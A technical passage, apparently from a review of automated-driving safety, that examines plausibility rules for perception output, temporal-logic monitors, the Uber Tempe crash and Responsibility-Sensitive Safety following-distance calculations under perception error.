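To test an object's height, the software needs its distance, which SMIRK can get from radar. A box *h* pixels tall at distance *Z* belongs to an object of height

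*H* = *hZ*/*f*,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, about 900 for SMIRK's camera. At 30 m, a box of 51 pixels corresponds to a person 1.7 m tall, and a box of 150 pixels to something 5 m tall.

The test for ground contact uses the same geometry. With a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, the feet of someone 30 m away should appear 45 pixels below the horizon. If the bounding box ends only 15 pixels below it, the object would be floating 1 m above the road. The tolerance has to grow with distance, because a half-degree error in the camera's tilt shifts the calculated height by 0.26 m at 30 m and by 0.7 m at 80 m.

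Limits on an object's speed are more sensitive to measurement errors. SMIRK's requirements allow a position error of 0.5 m and call for at least ten images a second. If the error is 0.5 m to the left in one frame and 0.5 m to the right in the next, a motionless pedestrian seems to move at 36 km/h. Three frames with alternating errors imply an acceleration of 200 m/s². Over a full second, the same errors add at most 1 m/s to the speed, so the software should compare positions over longer intervals, although this delays the check.

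Reasonable limits can easily reject ordinary data. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests trajectories against limits on tyre grip, acceleration, sideways speed and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). In four of its scenarios, even the trajectories used to train the traffic generator met all the limits only 84% to 96% of the time.

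Limits for each class also depend on correct labels. The mislabelled scooter riders that Abrecht and colleagues describe easily exceed 15 km/h. If the rule deletes objects that break the limit for their labelled class, the system will miss real objects that were only mislabelled.

### Rules that compare frames

*WorldLens* (2025) asks people to judge computer-generated driving videos by whether objects appear or vanish spontaneously, whether feet stay on the ground and whether distant things cover nearer ones. A program can apply the first of these criteria to a detector by tracking each object and predicting its next position. If that position is in view and nothing nearer covers it, the detector should report the object there.

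A confirmation rule suppresses brief false alarms by ignoring an object until it has appeared in several frames. If the rule requires three detections at ten frames a second, confirmation comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first detection, and a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m in that time. Each frame in which the detector misses the object adds another 2 m.

SMIRK limits such misses by requiring that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image. Another requirement allows the detector to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. If misses at that rate were independent from frame to frame, only about 96% of sequences would pass, and reaching 99% would take a miss rate of about 3%. Real misses are seldom independent, because a person's pose and the light hardly change in half a second.

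### One temporal-logic rule over five frames

Engineers can write these rules as ordinary code or in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. A temporal logic gives each rule an exact meaning and lets one program check them all. Standard temporal logics describe a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle, but the number of objects a detector reports varies from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) therefore adds statements about "every object" or "some object" in a frame, and about each object's class and confidence score. An extension called STQL also covers the position and overlap of bounding boxes.

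Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that checks such formulas while the perception system runs. One of their rules, in slightly simplified notation, is

∀*a*: (P(*a*) > 0.8 ∧ Inside(*a*)) ⇒ Previous ∃*b*: (*b* = *a* ∧ P(*b*) > 0.7).

If an object in the current frame has a detector confidence above 0.8 and its bounding box is not close to the edge of the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7. The tracking software matches objects between frames by giving them identity numbers.

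The table applies the rule to three invented road users, all well inside the image. A dash means that the detector reports nothing.

| Frame | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Child | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | – | No earlier frame to compare |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | – | Holds |
| 3 | 0.60 | – | – | Holds |
| 4 | 0.88 | – | – | Violated by the pedestrian |
| 5 | 0.86 | – | 0.92 | Violated by the child |

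In frame 3, the pedestrian's confidence is too low for the rule to apply. In frame 4, it applies again, and the dip to 0.60 in the previous frame violates it, so the alarm comes one frame late. The cyclist's disappearance after frame 2 causes no violation because the rule only checks objects in the current frame against earlier frames. The child stepping out from behind a van violates the rule even though the detection is correct. Deleting every object that violates this rule would remove the child just when the vehicle may need to react.

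Reversing the rule fixes the first two problems. If every object detected with high confidence in the previous frame must still be present in the current one, the pedestrian and the cyclist both cause violations in frame 3. The rule then needs an exception for objects that move behind something else.

Another PerceMon rule requires at least 30% of an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide can therefore move at most 0.42 m sideways between frames. At ten frames a second, that is 15 km/h, so a fast runner crossing the road violates the rule at any distance, even without the car's own motion.

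Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the tool in the CARLA simulator, with scenes such as a cyclist crossing a dark road. They measured its speed, not how many errors it found. The confidence rule took 0.014 ms per frame with five objects and 0.54 ms with ten. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of object variables in a formula, so complex rules can become slow. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a successor, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, that combines TQTL with a logic of space. It can express more than TQTL, but monitoring can also be computationally expensive, according to the paper.

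### What model assertions found

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) uses short Python functions instead of a logic. A model assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an error seems, or 0 if it finds nothing. The researchers ran four assertions on vehicle detectors, using street video recorded at night and the nuScenes driving data, and inspected 50 random cases that each assertion had flagged.

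| Assertion | What it flags | Flagged cases with a real model error |
|---|---|---|
| flicker | An object disappears and soon returns | 48 of 50 |
| appear | An object is present only briefly | 44 of 50 |
| multibox | Three boxes overlap heavily | 50 of 50 |
| agree | A lidar box overlaps no camera box | 49 of 50 |

Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. The flags were usually right, though even 50 correct flags out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 94%. The results don't show how many errors the assertions missed. The assertions also need frequent frames. Kang and colleagues could not use the flicker assertion on nuScenes because its data came only twice a second.

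Assertions can find errors that a confidence threshold cannot. In the night video, some of the errors they found had higher confidence than 94% of all boxes. Kang and colleagues also used the assertions to generate training labels without human help. Retraining on these labels raised the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 34.4 to 49.9 on the night video and from 10.6 to 14.1 on nuScenes.

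Correcting a flagged error sometimes means adding a detection rather than removing one. When a car flickers in and out of the detections, the error is often in the frame where it is missing, and the right correction is to add a box there. Kang and colleagues' software can do this by averaging the car's position before and after the gap. An automated vehicle can't wait for the later frame while driving, so it has to extrapolate from earlier ones.

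The agreement check has similar limits. It shows that at least one sensor's model is wrong, but not which one. The version Kang and colleagues published also checks in only one direction, so a camera object with no lidar match passes.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) proposes a more detailed comparison. A physical model uses a vehicle's predicted position, size and heading to calculate where radar reflections should appear. The software then computes the Wasserstein distance between the expected and observed reflections, which measures how far one set would have to move to match the other. A prediction with the wrong heading can therefore fail the test even if the box is in the right place. The method tests only objects that the perception model has predicted, so it can't find any that the model missed.

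### Gating unfamiliar images in SMIRK

Plausibility rules can't cover an image unlike anything in the training data, because the detector may then return a wrong but perfectly plausible box. SMIRK therefore also tests whether the image itself is familiar. The process starts when the radar detects an object with a time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) of less than 4 seconds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a stationary object is then less than 78 m away. The latest camera image passes through these stages:

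1. A neural network, YOLOv5, looks for a pedestrian.
2. If it finds one, an anomaly detector tests whether the image resembles the training data.
3. The rule engine applies its plausibility checks.
4. If the combined confidence exceeds a threshold, the car brakes.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained on familiar images, it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. Such a detector typically rejects an image when the average squared difference between the image and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold.

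This gate has to be learned because an engineer can write a rule that pedestrians stand on the ground, but not one that defines which combinations of about 360,000 pixels resemble a set of training images. Only the threshold is written by hand. The score it applies to comes from a second network, which can fail together with the detector, for example if both learned from images with the same gaps.

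The simulated pedestrians in SMIRK's training data are men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and sweatshirts, and male road workers. The gate should reject unfamiliar objects such as cones, boxes and spheres. But it may also reject an image of a girl in a raincoat as unfamiliar, in which case SMIRK doesn't brake.

The car brakes for a pedestrian only if the detector recognises them and every later check accepts the detection. Suppose the detector recognises 93% of pedestrians and each of two later checks wrongly rejects 2% of those it receives. The car then brakes for only 89% of pedestrians.

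Borg and colleagues accepted this because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but cannot counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. In an earlier description, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), the system asks the driver to take over when an image is highly unusual. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it should slow down when an image is unfamiliar.

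Newer monitors also rely on learned parts. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal logic to embeddings, the numerical summaries that a network produces from sensor data. In robot manipulation tasks, the monitor's results closely matched what actually happened. The logic is exact, but whether a statement such as "the gripper holds the cup" counts as true depends on the network.

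### Evidence that the Tempe software discarded

In the Tempe crash, the rules in Uber's software discarded the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road, even though the software never deleted her from its object list. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
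|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

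Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.8 m, about the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.5 seconds before impact. The software ignored her earlier positions after each change of label, though they would have shown that she was crossing. Even when it labelled her a bicycle for about a second without interruption, it predicted that she would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators trained for such encounters.

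A simple consistency rule could have kept the object's history and slowed the car whenever the object's label changed back and forth. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the label had already changed from vehicle to other and back, which left enough time to stop the car with moderate braking.

The one-second pause in braking then removed the last chance to reduce the impact. Uber's limit on jerk, 5 m/s³, would have weakened the braking even without the pause, since reaching the full 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds at that rate. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts that time to 0.35 seconds. With the new limit and no pause, the car would have hit her at about 10 or 11 m/s instead of 17 m/s.

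Braking can also prevent a collision when the car can't stop in time, because it gives a pedestrian more time to get clear. Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so real results would probably be worse, but the simulation still shows the flaw in Uber's rule of braking hard only if the car could avoid the collision.

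### Which rules may delete an object

A failed check is evidence of an error in the object's description, but seldom evidence that the road is empty. If a "pedestrian" moves at 25 km/h, the software should treat the label as unreliable and keep the object. If the label keeps changing, it should keep the track and plan for the most dangerous class. If an object disappears when nothing is blocking the view, it should plan for a second or two as if something is still there. None of these responses requires the software to determine which measurement was right.

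Deleting a detected object requires positive evidence that its space is free, such as lidar beams that pass through its bounding box and hit the road behind it. A lack of lidar points is weaker evidence, because a dark or wet surface may return no signal. An object shouldn't be deleted just because it fails a size limit or looks unfamiliar.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) gives a formal basis for treating the deletion of detected objects differently from their addition. It considers planners in which each object requires a certain amount of braking and the car applies the largest amount required. If one object requires 6 m/s² and another 2 m/s², the car brakes at 6 m/s². Deleting an object can therefore never increase the braking, and adding one can never reduce it. If the first object turns out to be a false detection, braking falls to 2 m/s², and the method then checks further regions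 where an unseen object could change that decision, stopping once it has checked them all.

Adding an object is not always cautious when the planner can choose between paths, because a false object in the car's own lane may make the car swerve into the next one. If the rule layer's checks are inconclusive, it should lower the speed without affecting the choice of path.

Some recent designs allow learned models to delete detected objects. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), an agent compares camera and lidar data and uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to correct false and missed detections. A rule-based verifier checks the planned path only after these corrections. If the agent wrongly removes a real obstacle, the verifier checks the path as if the obstacle weren't there. Intel's rule that learned filters can't delete clear lidar evidence would prevent this error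 for large obstacles.

### The case for suppression

The main objection to never suppressing doubtful objects is that the car will brake for things that aren't there, which is dangerous as well as uncomfortable. Borg and colleagues rate unnecessary emergency braking as potentially fatal, and the NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in automated mode before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the report doesn't say how many followed false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a developmental system. It objected to the loss of protection, particularly because the software would not brake hard when doing so could only reduce the severity of a crash, not prevent it.

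Uber removed the pause gradually after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result provides little evidence about faster roads.

Developers can also reduce the conflict during training. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an object detector with penalties for collisions, passing too close to obstacles and unnecessary braking. The fine-tuned detector led to safer driving in simulation than the original.

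A car can also brake gently while it confirms an obstacle. Suppose it is travelling at 19.3 m/s, as in Tempe, and needs one second to confirm the obstacle before braking at 7 m/s². It needs 46 m to stop if it doesn't brake during that second, and 37 m if it brakes at 3 m/s². A false alarm then slows the car by 3 m/s, which following drivers can handle much more easily than an emergency stop.

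## Safe distances when perception may be wrong

An object can pass every plausibility check and still be slightly nearer or slower than the perception system estimates. Such errors matter most for rules that calculate a required distance from positions and speeds. The best-known rule of this kind is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of careful driving developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

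RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It isn't meant to keep the car out of every accident, because a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't escape if the drivers around it steer into it.

### The following distance, term by term

RSS considers a gap safe if the following car can avoid a collision even when three things happen. The lead car brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The follower keeps accelerating throughout its response time. It then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The required gap is the distance that the follower covers minus the distance that the lead car covers:

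*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*).

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* the lead car's speed, *ρ* the response time and *a* the follower's highest acceleration during that time. The follower brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the lead car at a rate of at most *B*. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s².

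| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | Travel at the current speed during the response time | 10.0 m |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra travel from accelerating during that time | 0.4 m |
| (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) | Braking from 21.5 m/s to a stop | 57.8 m |
| −*u*²/(2*B*) | The lead car's braking distance | −25.0 m |
| *d* | Required gap | 43.2 m |

The half second of acceleration adds 8.2 m to the required gap, which would be 35 m if the follower held its speed. Most of the increase comes from having to brake from 21.5 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

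The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. This is enough because, once the cars have the same speed, the lead car is the slower one and the gap shrinks until both are stationary, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. This holds only if the follower brakes less hard than the lead car. If the values were reversed, with 8 m/s² for the follower and 4 m/s² for the lead car, the formula would give a gap of zero, although the follower would gain about 2.4 m on the lead car before falling back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest assuming stronger braking for a robotic car than for a human driver, so developers who do this need to check that case separately.

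When the gap becomes too short, RSS requires the follower to make a "proper response". It may carry on as before for the response time, but must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each proper response ends without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. When several vehicles are nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

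### How small errors use up the gap

Now suppose perception overstates the gap by 2 m and the lead car's speed by 2 m/s.

| | Perceived | True |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's speed | 20 m/s | 18 m/s |
| Gap | 43.2 m | 41.2 m |
| Required gap | 43.2 m | 47.9 m |

The rule accepts the gap, although it is 6.7 m too short. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does no better than the rule assumes, they collide at about 7.3 m/s (26 km/h). The follower would barely avoid the collision if it held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating. The formula's cautious assumptions therefore happen to offset some perception errors, but only when the car does better than those assumptions.

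The speed error accounts for 4.7 m of the shortfall, more than twice as much as the error in the gap. Position errors of half a metre, as with SMIRK's pedestrians, can cause the speed error, but radar avoids this problem by measuring speed directly.

Oncoming traffic leaves even less room for error, because the two stopping distances add up instead of partly cancelling. With the same response time and acceleration, and both cars braking at 4 m/s², two cars driving towards each other at 20 m/s each need 136 m between them. If one of them is really travelling at 22 m/s, they need another 12 m.

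Even the braking value assumed for the vehicle in front can depend on perception. *Uncertainty-aware RSS* (2023) points out that different types of vehicle require different distances, and proposes using object recognition to tell them apart. If the software assumed that lorries brake at no more than 5 m/s², it would need only 28 m behind a lorry in the example. It would then leave 15 m too little behind a car wrongly labelled as a lorry.

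### Safety Force Field

NVIDIA's counterpart to RSS compares areas instead of distances. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives every road user a safety procedure, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while following the road or holding its course. The car's claimed set is all the places it could occupy at each future moment if it braked at least that hard, up to its physical limit. Before two claimed sets overlap, each road user must start its safety procedure or do something at least as good.

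In the car-following example, this rule gives a gap of 25 m, the difference between the two braking distances. It leaves out reaction time because Nistér and colleagues want to define how a car behaves on the road regardless of how fast its computer is, so each developer has to add a margin for delay. Half a second at constant speed adds 10 m, which brings the gap to the 35 m that RSS would require without acceleration.

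The two methods differ more when cars also move sideways. Nistér and colleagues argue that a rule with separate distances ahead and to the side can't allow a car to edge diagonally into a congested lane, because at some point the car is closer to its neighbour than both distances allow. Claimed sets combine both directions, so they can permit the manoeuvre. They still need each object's position, shape and speed, and an error in any of these moves the edge of a claimed set, just as it changes the RSS distance.

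### Margins for the worst case

The simplest protection is to assume the largest error that perception is expected to make. If the measured gap may be up to 2 m too long and the lead car's measured speed up to 2 m/s too high, the software calculates the safe distance for a lead car at 18 m/s instead of the measured 20 m/s, then adds 2 m. In the example, this raises the required measured gap from 43.2 m to 49.9 m. Safety Force Field does much the same with confidence intervals, using the limits that place an obstacle nearest to the car and give it the highest speed towards the car.

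The car keeps this margin even when perception is exactly right. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with gaps of 43.2 m and 1,310 with gaps of 49.9 m. The margin also doesn't protect against an error of 3 m/s. Nistér and colleagues treat values outside the confidence interval as a different kind of error, along with missed objects and wrong labels. For these, they propose running three or more perception systems and allowing only the actions that the majority permits.

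*VLM-CASE* (2026) extends the RSS distance by a buffer that grows with speed and shrinks as the view ahead improves, reaching zero in ideal visibility. The full buffer is a fixed distance plus a distance proportional to speed. With a fixed distance of 2 m and half a second of travel, for example, it would be 12 m at 20 m/s. A moderate loss of visibility adds little of this buffer, while a severe loss adds nearly all of it. The design also limits the assumed braking to what the reported road surface allows.

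A safety margin that adapts to conditions wastes less road than a constant one, but it depends on an estimate of those conditions. One paper's title indicates that its design uses a vision-language model to adapt the envelope. If such a model mistook thin fog for clear air, it would remove the margin as perception was getting worse. A minimum margin that the model can't reduce would limit the effect of such an error.

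### Margins set by a risk threshold

The largest possible perception error is often so large that no car could drive with a margin for it. Developers can instead decide how often they will accept a gap that is too short. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) require the car to apply an envelope whose probability of being smaller than the one it would use if it could observe everything perfectly stays below a chosen threshold.

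Suppose the errors in the measured gap and in the lead car's speed are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 m and 1 m/s. Near 20 m/s, each 1 m/s of speed error changes the required following distance by about 2.5 m, so the combined error has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2.5²), or about 2.7 m.

| Accepted probability that the gap is too short | Margin | Required measured gap |
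|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 m | 47.6 m |
| 1% | 6.3 m | 49.4 m |
| 0.1% | 8.3 m | 51.5 m |
| 1 in a million | 12.8 m | 56.0 m |

Going from 1% to one in a million takes just 6.5 m more, but only if the errors follow a normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. A detector that occasionally confuses a car with the one ahead of it makes errors of 10 m or more much more often than such a distribution predicts. A normal distribution fitted to ordinary errors therefore can't give the probability of these large ones, so the last row of the table is much less reliable than the first.

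The threshold limits how often the gap may be too short, not how often the car may crash, because a crash also requires the lead car to brake hard at that moment. Even so, at a threshold of 1%, a car that always drives at the limit would be too close for about 36 seconds per hour.

Bernhard and colleagues applied their method to RSS and compared it with several other safety architectures in a simulated highway merge. They found that developers could adjust the balance between safety and performance through the risk level and the amount of perception uncertainty. Making this trade-off explicit is useful, but a simulated merge can't show whether a real perception system's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

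*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a related method called PURSS, a version of RSS for uncertain perception. PURSS uses a set of possible traffic situations that contains the true situation with a stated confidence. The car may take only actions that are safe in every situation in the set. If the confidence is 99%, the chosen action is safe with a probability of at least 99%. The probability may be higher because an action can be safe even when the true situation is missing from the set.

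### Correcting the estimate itself

The software can replace the measured gap with a more cautious estimate instead of enlarging the required distance. This requires knowing which actual situations could have produced a given measurement.

A perception contract gives, for each true situation, the set of outputs that the perception model may return. The contract is valid if the model's outputs always stay within this set and the controller keeps the car safe whichever output in the set it receives. Engineers can then analyse the controller without analysing the neural network. Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping and the automated landing of a drone.

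The car has only the model's output, not the true situation. The software therefore uses the contract to find every true situation that could have produced that output, a set called the preimage. Suppose that, under the contract, the reported gap is always between 95% and 110% of the true gap. A reading of 44 m can then come from any true gap between 40 m and 46.3 m. If the required gap is 43.2 m, the car brakes even though the reading is above it, because the true gap could be as short as 40 m.

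Real perception models have no known limits of this kind, so researchers estimate them from data. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposed learning a function that directly returns a set of possible true values. Ideally, the set always contains the true value, but the paper allows functions that are only approximately correct.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the idea while the car is driving. Their perception system consists of YOLOv8n, which detects the vehicle ahead, LaneNet, which finds the lane, and a depth camera. It reports the gap, the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading relative to the lane. The correction then has three steps:

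1. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables instead of fixed numbers, receives these three values. Running it many times gives many possible true states, which together serve as the preimage.
2. A hand-written formula scores each state by how close it is to a collision or to leaving the lane, and selects the riskiest one from which the car can still stay safe.
3. The unchanged controller receives the values that perfect perception would report for that state.

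Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe if the preimage always contains the true state, if the controller would be safe with perfect perception, and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The last condition is natural for braking, since braking hard enough for a 40 m gap is also enough for a 45 m gap. It is less obvious for steering, because a sharp left turn that saves a car near the right edge of the lane may be wrong for a car already left of centre, and the preimage can contain both positions. The formula also selects one complete state, and if that state is the riskiest because of its lane position, its gap need not be the shortest in the set.

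### Results in 54 cruise-control scenarios

To train the Bayesian network, Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 pairs of true states and perceived values from three hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, in 20 kinds of weather. They then tested adaptive cruise control with lane keeping in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads (a left bend, a right bend and a straight road), six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All the controllers used the RSS formula for emergency braking.

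The car finished all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception, but only the nine clear-weather scenarios with learned perception. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe and kept the nine clear-weather scenarios safe. The researchers deliberately chose five kinds of extreme weather, so the 45 failures don't indicate how often such a car would fail in ordinary driving.

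| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic control | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues found in the logs of the 12 remaining failures that the true state had been outside the learned set, so the proof no longer applied. The results also differed strongly between the three steering controllers, even though all three used the same perception models and correction. Some controllers probably tolerate a wrong state estimate better than others.

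The learned set contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data, so about one reading in eleven violated the proof's condition. Many of the 33 successful runs probably included such readings. The runs are good evidence that the correction often helps, but they do not demonstrate the guarantee. Miao and colleagues point out that any method that learns the set from data has this problem.

In the 33 scenarios that the correction made safe, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, and at most 5.2% longer. The uncorrected system failed in all 33, so it can't serve as a baseline. In the clear-weather scenarios, where the car was already safe without correction, the average delay was 2.6%. The two delays are similar, probably because the Bayesian network receives only the three perceived values and no information about the weather. A gap reading of 44 m therefore leads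 to the same kind of preimage in fog as in sunshine.

The correction also needs perception to report a distance to the vehicle ahead. Miao and colleagues show a bad-weather scene in which the detector misses the vehicle ahead entirely. A car using the correction would therefore still need a separate check for missed obstacles, such as the lidar monitors from Intel and Illinois.

### How much a proven distance rule guarantees

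*Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver assistance, promises "formal mathematical guarantees" of safety when all road users comply. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports the mathematics with a formal model of the RSS rule for cars travelling in the same direction. It uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which checks proofs about moving systems, to show that cars following the rule don't collide. It also proves that the rule is optimal within the model.

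A proof about the model applies to a real car only if the model's inputs are right. The formula produces a distance for each object that perception reports, so a missed object imposes no limit. The only missed objects that RSS and Safety Force Field allow for are those hidden from the car's sensors. Safety Force Field assumes that someone may be moving behind a parked car or around a blind corner. This works because the software can identify the areas its sensors can't cover. But if a detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, the software treats the area as visible and empty.

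The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking values. If the lead car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the follower needs a gap of 48.2 m, and at 43.2 m it may hit the lead car at about 6 m/s. The result is worse if the lead car crashes into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. The follower then needs 68.2 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so with a gap of 43.2 m it hits the lead car at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). If it brakes at 8 m/s² after the response time, it stops about 4 m short of the lead car. The rule requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and a good emergency braking system would use all the available grip.

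*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a critique of RSS, finds that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard to ensure safety while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. It suggests dividing the operational design domain into smaller domains instead of putting probability distributions into the equations. The uncertainty then becomes whether the car has selected the domain that matches its surroundings.

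The defenders reply that a rule without assumptions would be useless. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that a car required never to hit the one in front would have to assume that it could brake as hard as the hardest-braking vehicle in the world. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the lead car could stop instantly and the follower would have to treat every car in front as stationary. In their example, the gap would grow to 68.2 m, and the lane would carry about 980 cars an hour instead of 1,500. They propose that regulators set reasonable values for these assumptions, since every driver makes similar ones about others.

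An assumed limit works well for braking, because a regulator can decide that 8 m/s² is reasonable and investigators can check after a crash whether the lead car exceeded it. But no regulation can determine how far a camera misjudges a distance in rain. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception errors separately and rely on redundant sensing, in which at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. They claim that this can meet a target of one fatality per billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The arithmetic is plausible if the failures are independent, since two subsystems that each fail once in 32,000 hours would then fail together about once in a billion hours. The calculation would not hold if fog affected both subsystems at once.

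### Stating the assumptions under IEEE 2846

The debate about reasonable values led the engineering association IEEE (2022) to publish the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. The RSS value for the lead car's hardest braking is an assumption of this kind. Developers can also use the standard with models other than RSS.

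IEEE has since added an amendment and a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024. The recommended practice helps developers identify the relevant scenarios and road users, find suitable values for the assumptions and update those values as a scene unfolds. It also covers checking the values against different performance targets.

This makes safety models easier to compare. If one company assumes that lead cars brake at 6 m/s² and another assumes 8, a reviewer can see that the first company's cars will follow more closely, and can ask for the evidence. But IEEE's working group on behavioural safety states that perception and prediction errors are outside the standard's scope, and that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer could justify every braking value in the example and still have a car that follows 6.7 m too closely because it misjudges the lead car's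 speed and position.

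## Limiting the commands of end-to-end driving models

Distance rules need the position and speed of every object, but an end-to-end model may not output either. Such a model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or a driving command. Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies developing these systems. Training can improve the whole network at once, which reduces the errors that arise where separately built stages meet.

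Without an object list, a rule layer can still limit the model's commands or, if the model outputs a path, check whether the car can physically follow it. To check the path for collisions, the layer also needs the positions of obstacles.

Many end-to-end models provide some of this information as side outputs. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) used TransFuser++ in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*. This model also learns to find objects, estimate depth, and label the camera image and a top-down map, and these extra tasks make its driving more robust. Waymo's research model EMMA turns camera data into planned paths, objects and road elements, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

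However, the side outputs come from the same network as the path, which limits the errors a check can find. A check can detect the contradiction if the network reports a pedestrian but plans a path through her. But if the network mistakes a fallen tree for a shadow, the tree will probably be missing from the object list too, and the path will pass the check.

### Five rules for throttle, brake and steering

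In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a rule layer, or "safety guard", to a trained end-to-end model without retraining it. The model, TransFuser v6 (TFv6), combines camera, lidar and radar data and predicts a target speed and waypoints along its planned path. Just before a command reaches the simulated vehicle, the safety guard checks it against five rules and changes it if necessary.

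The command consists of two numbers: *u*, which ranges from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the steering command *s*, which also ranges from −1 to 1. Each rule limits one of them.

| Rule | Limits | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|
| No collision on the planned path | *u* | The network's waypoints and detections, plus radar |
| Speed limit | *u* | The car's own speed |
| Stop at red lights | *u* | The network's top-down map, with its object detector as a backup |
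| Give way to pedestrians | *u* | The network's detections |
| No sharp steering at speed | *s* | The car's own speed |

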